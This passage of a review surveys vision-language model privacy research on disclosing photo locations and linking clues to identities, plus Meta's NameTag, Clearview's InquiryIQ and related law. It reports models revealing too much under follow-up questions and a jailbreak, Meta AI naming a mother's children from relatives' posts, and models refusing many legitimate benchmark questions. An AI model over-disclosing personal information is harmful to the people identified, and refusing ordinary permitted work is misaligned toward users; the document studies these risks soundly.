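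In *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?*, Yang, Mendes and colleagues (2026) want the model to decide whether to disclose a photo's location based on the photo's context, following Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity. For example, the model should name the place in a tourist's photo of the replica Eiffel Tower in Las Vegas, but not in a photo of a political protest, because the location could help identify the protesters.

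They selected 1,200 real photos, most of them with people in them, and had annotators decide how much of each photo's location a model should reveal: nothing (or only something vaguer than the country), the country or city, or the exact place. The annotators first answered six other questions, such as whether a face was visible and whether the photographer seemed to want to show the location. Two people labelled the same 200 photos and agreed closely on the right level of detail (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83, where 1 is perfect). Part of this agreement must come from the guidelines, under which annotators were to withhold the location by default for protests, unlawful acts and children.

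The researchers then asked models where each photo was and compared the level of detail in the answer with the annotators' choice.

| Model | Matched the annotators | Revealed too much | Revealed too little | Revealed too much after follow-up questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 49.7% | 38.9% | 11.4% | 60.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.3% | 11.5% | 39.2% | 18.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.5% | 45.6% | 6.9% | 47.5% |
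| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 47.6% | 7.1% | 57.5% |

None of the 14 models tested matched the annotators more often than o3. Choosing at random would match them 33% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 did about as well as o3 overall but made the opposite mistake, often withholding places that the annotators thought were fine to name. Claude's errors are better for privacy but less helpful to someone trying to identify a monument.

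How much the models revealed also depended on how people asked. o3 revealed too much only 10.6% of the time under a known jailbreak, far less often than under ordinary follow-up questions. It may have recognised the jailbreak as an attack but not flagged a series of polite questions. The same jailbreak raised GPT-5's rate to 61.1%.

Yang and colleagues chose sensitive and difficult photos, so these rates don't describe everyday use. The rates also measure how specific an answer is, not whether it is right. After follow-up questions, o3 named an exact location for 97% of the photos whose owners didn't seem to want to share where they were taken. Across all the photos, it came within 1 km of the true location only 31% of the time, so most of those exact locations were probably wrong.

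### Teaching a model to judge the picture

Simply telling a model to be careful doesn't work very well. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*, gave a written privacy policy to Llama 3.2 11B, a small open model. With the policy, the model revealed too much in 24% of cases, down from 41%, but too little in 41%, up from 21%. Its overall agreement with the annotators got slightly worse.

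Chen's group found that models often seem to encode the right level of detail internally but don't answer at that level. Before answering, a model represents the photo and question as a long list of numbers. A simple statistical test on these numbers predicted the annotators' choice 54% to 59% of the time, while the same four models' answers matched it only 28% to 47% of the time.

The researchers used this to adjust the models while they were generating answers. They reduced the internal numbers to a single score and used two cut-off points to assign each photo to one of the three levels of detail. If the location was to be withheld, they shifted the model's internal state towards that of its vaguer answers. If an exact place was to be given, they shifted it the other way, and for the country or city they left the model alone. With this method, Llama revealed too much in 28% of cases and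 too little in 18%, both less often than before.

Llama still disagreed with the annotators 46% of the time. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can also leave the adjustment out, so it mainly protects people from users of services whose operators apply it.

The aim itself also has a problem. Contextual integrity depends on who is passing information to whom, but Yang's and Chen's groups decided the right level of detail from the picture alone. The model can't tell whether the person asking took an old holiday photo and forgot where, or is a stranger who copied it. The annotators also had to guess what the photographer wanted. The organisers of a protest, for example, may well want everyone to know where it is. *GeoCloak* (2026) gives another example, OpenBenches, a site that relies on people deliberately sharing photos with their locations.

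### Editing the photo before sharing it

A photo's owner can't control which model a stranger will use but can change the photo, though hiding the location this way is hard. Luo and colleagues tried blurring the revealing parts of photos, but other clues to the location remained. Adding visual noise either made the picture worse or interfered with harmless uses such as reading text.

Shi's group instead built GeoShift, a tool that edits a photo so that it looks as if it was taken somewhere else. A model picks a false location with a similar climate, landscape and density of buildings, and plans a few small changes to match it. An image editor then makes the changes. In one example, the tool moved a harbour scene from San Diego to Sydney by changing a ship's name, some text and a flag, and adding a faint watermark with a false place and date.

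When Gemini-3-Flash planned the edits, the share of photos that an attacker could place within 1 km of the true location fell from 25.71% to 3.81% if the attacker used Gemini-3-Flash, and from 16.95% to 2.48% if the attacker used GPT-5-mini. The shares placed within 25 km fell to 12.00% and 9.14%, respectively. Misdirection worked much better than deletion. When the researchers only removed the clues, GPT-5-mini still placed 10.86% of the photos within 1 km.

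The protection is weaker against an attacker who knows about it. With three guesses, Gemini-3-Flash came within 1 km of the true location for 9.02% of the edited photos. In 65% of the defence's failures, the edits didn't fit together, and the attacking model detected the conflict and rejected the false clues. Most of the other failures involved photos with something too distinctive for small edits to disguise.

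Editing a photo costs only about 6 cents and takes about 36 seconds. A bigger drawback is that the photo is no longer accurate. The tool changed about three things in each picture on average, and it changed signs in every case where it misled a model that had previously found the location. The changes may not matter in a selfie, but someone who wants to remember a particular street may not want a false name on it. The false location is also a real place, so a convincing edit could conceivably send an unwanted visitor to someone else's neighbourhood.

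The owner also has to trust the tool with the information it is meant to protect. GeoShift needs the photo's true location, as does *GeoCloak*, which keeps editing until its own model can no longer find the place. In the GeoShift tests, the original photo also went to Google's image editor, even when Qwen-3-VL, an open model on a local computer, planned the edits. With Qwen-3-VL's plans, Gemini-3-Flash still located 9.33% of the photos to within 1 km. Shi and colleagues suggest running everything on the user's own device, but they haven't tested how well that would work.

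An attacker can also compare several photos of the same house. If the tool makes one look as if it was taken in Sydney and another in Lisbon, the attacker can tell that something is wrong. Shi and colleagues propose giving all the photos the same false location, but that wouldn't cover an unedited photo posted by a neighbour.

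## 2025 and 2026: linking clues to a name, and the surveillance concerns

A neighbour's photo can reveal a person's name as well as their address. Suppose a man posts a picture of a street party with his own face blurred, and a neighbour posts another that shows him in the same green jacket, standing next to his wife. If the neighbour's caption names the wife, a single search would probably find the man's name. A model could help with every step without recognising his face, so training it to refuse to recognise faces wouldn't prevent this.

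Identity linkage means recognising that separate images, documents or clues concern the same person. It leads to re-identification when it connects an unnamed person in a picture to a name or a known record. A tattoo or a distinctive coat can connect two photos, and a parcel label or a prescription on a table may supply the name. The requests involved often look ordinary, because people routinely ask models to read labels and compare jackets.

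Clues that contain no name can still narrow the search. In a city of a million people, if one person in 200 is a nurse, one nurse in ten is the right age, and one in a hundred of those lives on the right few streets, about five candidates remain. This is only a rough estimate, because real traits are not independent. One more photo might then be enough to identify the right candidate.

### MultiPriv's test of identity linkage

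Most earlier privacy tests for vision-language models measured whether a model could spot or read private information, such as a phone number. *MultiPriv* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark first released in November 2025, also tested whether models could work out who the information was about.

The benchmark uses 40 invented people to test this without exposing anyone real. Each has ten images and a written profile that ties a name, face or fingerprint to details such as a home address and travel history. The simpler tasks use 1,119 images, mostly from public research datasets. The benchmark has 7,414 questions in English and Chinese and covers 36 kinds of private information.

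Four of the nine tasks test perception, such as finding a face in an image or copying out a card number. In the other five, the model has to:

- decide whether different images show the same person, using shared details
- infer one private fact about someone from another
- follow a chain of clues, for example from a face to a location to an identity
- match known private facts to the right person across several samples
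- combine text and images to infer something sensitive about a particular person

Sun and colleagues define the risk from an answer as a small value, ε, if the model doesn't link the information to the target person, and a much larger value, λ, if it does. The values differ because a medical form, for example, is more dangerous with a name attached. But such a small ε seems to understate the risk when the user can supply the missing link, as the newly married Be My Eyes tester did with his family photo.

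The group counted a refusal as a failure, just like a wrong answer. For some models this makes a large difference to the scores on the five linkage and inference tasks:

| Model | Refusal rate | Accuracy when it answered | Accuracy, counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.04 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| QvQ-72B | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
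| GPT-4o | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.46 |

When GPT-5 answered, it was right slightly more often than the open model Qwen3-VL, although its score in the last column is only about half as high. Sun and colleagues elsewhere put GPT-5's refusal rate at about 50%, which fits the other two figures better. Accuracy on answered questions may overstate the ability of models that refuse a lot, since the questions they answer could be easier.

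Counting refusals as failures makes sense for estimating what an ordinary user can get from a model, but it is much less informative about what someone could get by bypassing the refusals.

Some low scores are hard to interpret. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.46, far below the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the comparison of answered questions omits Pro. When the researchers set GPT-5 to reason at length, it refused 68% of the questions and its score fell to 0.10, which they take as a sign of more privacy-aware behaviour. But by those figures, GPT-5 was right on only about a third of the questions it answered, so something besides refusal must have lowered the score.

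Refusals also varied with language. GPT-5 refused 56% of the Chinese questions and 43% of the English ones, while Phi-3.5-Vision, a small Microsoft model, refused 28% and 8%. Across all the models, only about 8% of questions about matching facts to the right person and 4% of those about combining text with images were refused, although linkage mattered most in these tasks.

Size made little difference within the Qwen3-VL family: the version with 4 billion parameters scored 0.871, and the one with 32 billion scored 0.874.

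A model small enough to run on a home computer links clues about as well as one eight times its size, and no company can monitor or block what someone asks it. Prompting Qwen3-VL to identify the relevant details and link the evidence before answering raised its score from 0.86 to 0.93.

All of these results come from tidy, invented profiles, and the researchers gave the models the evidence. The tests did not include database searches or agents that collect information on their own. The scores therefore measure how well models connect clues that someone has already gathered, which is easier than finding those clues among millions of photos.

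### Profiling people from their posts

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks*, tested whether models could infer personal traits from social media. They generated over 500 fictional users and had six models infer 12 traits, such as age, job and health, from each user's posts and pictures. Their benchmark, PRISM, is unrelated to the Safe-LLaVA test of the same name. The models weren't asked for names, but traits like these can narrow a list of candidates.

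Adding pictures to the text raised the average score for age from 7 to 44 out of 100. Income stayed almost impossible to infer, with every model scoring below 6.

The researchers then compared four of the models with 20 computer science students, who could use search engines and language models. The students averaged 37 and took 486 minutes. Gemini averaged 54 in 196 minutes, and the fastest model, GLM, averaged 47 in under an hour.

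The published averages exaggerate the models' lead over the students. Averaging the 12 scores listed for each model gives 49 for Gemini and between 39 and 42 for the other three, while the students' published average of 37 is correct. So three of the four models were only slightly more accurate than the students, though all four were much faster. Speed may matter more than accuracy, because it affects how many people someone can profile.

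### Meta's NameTag

A product can also get around a model's refusals by pairing the model with a separate face recognition system. In 2024, two Harvard students used Meta's Ray-Ban glasses with the face search engine PimEyes to identify strangers on the Boston subway. Meta responded by pointing to the small light that shows when the glasses are recording.

Meta was soon planning a similar feature for its smart glasses, according to a February 2026 New York Times article available as the Oman Observer's *Meta to add facial recognition technology to its smart glasses* (2026). The feature, known internally as Name Tag, would let wearers identify people and get information about them through Meta's AI assistant. Meta was considering whether the feature should recognise only people connected to the wearer on a Meta platform, or also strangers with public accounts on sites such as Instagram. Two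 people familiar with the plans said it wouldn't let wearers look up just anyone.

According to an internal document from May 2025, Meta planned to offer the feature first to attendees of a conference for the blind, and then to the public. It didn't do so that year. The document also discussed launching "during a dynamic political environment", when Meta expected its likely critics to be busy with other things. Meta told the newspaper that it was still thinking through the options.

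The privacy group EPIC (2026) asked US regulators to block the plan. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026) in March, senators warned of stalking, harassment and mass surveillance.

On 4 June, WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* revealed that much of the system was already in the Meta AI app, which people had downloaded over 50 million times. Meta had added core parts as early as January but hadn't switched the feature on. WIRED worked out how it would operate:

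1. One model finds faces in the pictures from the glasses, another crops them, and a third turns each into a faceprint.
2. The app compares the faceprint with a collection on the user's phone, which Meta can update.
3. If there is a match, the app alerts the wearer. If not, it saves the cropped face in a folder marked "pending".

Two outside security researchers reproduced key parts of the analysis. It remained unclear whose faces the collection would include. With this design, a vision-language model that refuses to name anyone would offer no protection, because the face matcher would already have identified the person.

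Meta removed the code the next day. Its spokesman Andy Stone declined to explain the system, saying "the feature does not exist", and its chief technology officer called the reporting "incredibly misleading". WIRED noted that Meta also wouldn't say whether it had created a database of faces or whether the tool was meant for blind users. Meta later denied that the removal was related to the report, according to Constantin's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (2026).

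Sumsub's *Meta Faces Lawsuit Over Alleged Biometric Data Collection* (2026) describes a proposed class action filed in Illinois, reported in September. The plaintiffs allege that Meta used Facebook and Instagram photos without consent to develop NameTag, including photos of people who don't use either service. The court hasn't established whether this is true.

### Assistants that gather the clues

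By September 2026, Clearview AI, which sells face searches to police and other government agencies, was testing an assistant called InquiryIQ. According to Lacsina's *This AI can search the web and piece together your life*, the assistant starts from a possible face match and searches the web for the person's aliases, employers, addresses, social media accounts and associates. MultiPriv did not include this gathering step.

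If the face match is wrong, the assistant may compile an accurate profile of the wrong person, and the amount of detail could make the mistake more convincing. Clearview says that InquiryIQ is a prototype that it hasn't released to police, and that people would have to verify what it finds. The company also argues that automation could leave a clearer record of how an investigator reached a conclusion. That record would help a defendant challenge the identification, provided the defendant could see it.

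A complaint about Meta AI the same month concerned a video that Kalie Robins, a mother in Utah, posted of herself and one of her young daughters singing in a car. Robins hadn't named the girl in the video, and she said none of her posts on the account gave her children's names. No investigator was trying to identify the girl, but Meta AI suggested the question "Who's the child passenger?"

*Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook for Invasive Information* (Dupré, 2026) reports that when Robins clicked on a suggestion from Meta's AI assistant, it named both of her daughters. Further suggestions led it to give their ages, which it worked out from birthday posts and birth announcements. Much of the information came from relatives, including a grandmother who had shared a picture of one of the girls as a newborn.

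The assistant seems to have combined Robins's account with her relatives' posts. It could have done this without recognising the girl's face, and it also named her sister, which fits a search through family posts better than a face match. Nissenbaum's concept of contextual integrity clearly applies here too, because a grandmother who announces a birth to her friends doesn't expect the announcement to help answer a stranger's question about a video years later.

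### Which laws apply when there is no faceprint

Face recognition laws mostly regulate measuring faces, so they fit NameTag and Clearview much better than they fit a model that reads a badge.

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV. Clearview's database, which holds more than 70 billion images according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI Biometrics News*, is the kind the ban describes. The ban fits a vision-language model trained on captioned web photos less well, because the model can recognize famous faces but its developer hasn't built a database for matching them. If the model infers a name from a jacket and a caption, the ban almost certainly doesn't apply.

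The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) reaches further because its general rules cover any information about a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. A name inferred from context is therefore personal data, and a company that processes it needs a legal basis. The GDPR's stricter rules on biometric data apply when someone uses technical processing of physical or behavioural features to identify a person uniquely, so an ordinary photo doesn't automatically count. A private user may be exempt from the GDPR for purely personal activities, but that exemption doesn't cover the company running the model.

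Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act covers fingerprints, scans of face geometry and a few other identifiers. It excludes photographs and physical descriptions such as hair colour. NameTag's faceprints look like what the act was written for, but inferring someone's identity from a parcel label falls outside it. It is harder to say whether the act covers a general model that processes a face internally without producing a separate faceprint. Be My Eyes avoids the question by not describing faces in Illinois.

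Breaking these laws can be expensive. Meta paid $650 million to settle Illinois users' lawsuit over Facebook's old photo-tagging system, and agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion. Clearview reached a proposed settlement under the Illinois act that would stop it from selling access to its database to most US businesses, according to IAPP's *Proposed BIPA settlement halts Clearview AI's sales*. But Bloomberg Law's *Meta Glasses Create Biometric Gray Area for Privacy Enforcers* (2026) lists only Texas, Illinois and Washington as states with standalone biometric privacy laws. The Texas attorney general was investigating Meta's glasses by June.

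Clearview is fighting a fine from Britain's data protection regulator, arguing that its technology doesn't monitor people's behaviour (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). That argument would be harder to make for InquiryIQ, which looks up where people work and whom they know.

### Police, missing children and blind users

Government use of these tools is growing. US Customs and Border Protection signed contracts to use Clearview in its intelligence and targeting work, according to OECD's *CBP Deploys Clearview AI Facial Recognition, Raising Privacy and Rights Concerns* (2026). *Flock's new AI tool lets police search people by movement* (Constantin, 2026) describes another product, which lets police search for people by how they travel, without a face, a name, a number plate or a suspected crime. Such a search can begin with a pattern that many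 innocent people share.

The same abilities can also help people. Clearview supported an operation on Long Island that located 34 missing children and teenagers, according to the company press release *Long Island Missing Child Rescue Operation Results in Successful Location* (Police1, 2026). The figure covers the whole operation, so it doesn't show how many were found with the help of face recognition. The US Bureau of Indian Affairs published a notice seeking six Clearview accounts for missing-person investigations, but Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*, found that the bureau had already been using the service for months.

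Journalists may need to establish who is in a video and where it was filmed before they can report on it, but a stalker might ask the same questions. Restricting a tool to vetted users is one way to tell them apart, though it doesn't prevent misuse by users who pass the vetting, and it would exclude many freelancers.

Mike Buckley, the chief executive of Be My Eyes, said he had talked with Meta for a year about glasses that recognise faces, and called the technology "so important and powerful" for people with little or no sight. The president of the National Federation of the Blind said he would support offering the glasses at its conference, but knew of no specific plan for this.

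If the glasses recognized only friends who had agreed to it, they could tell a blind wearer which friend had just walked into the room without naming strangers. Some testers wanted more than that in 2023. The glasses would also still have to scan everyone's face to find the friends, so it matters whether the app keeps the other faces, as it did in the code that WIRED found.
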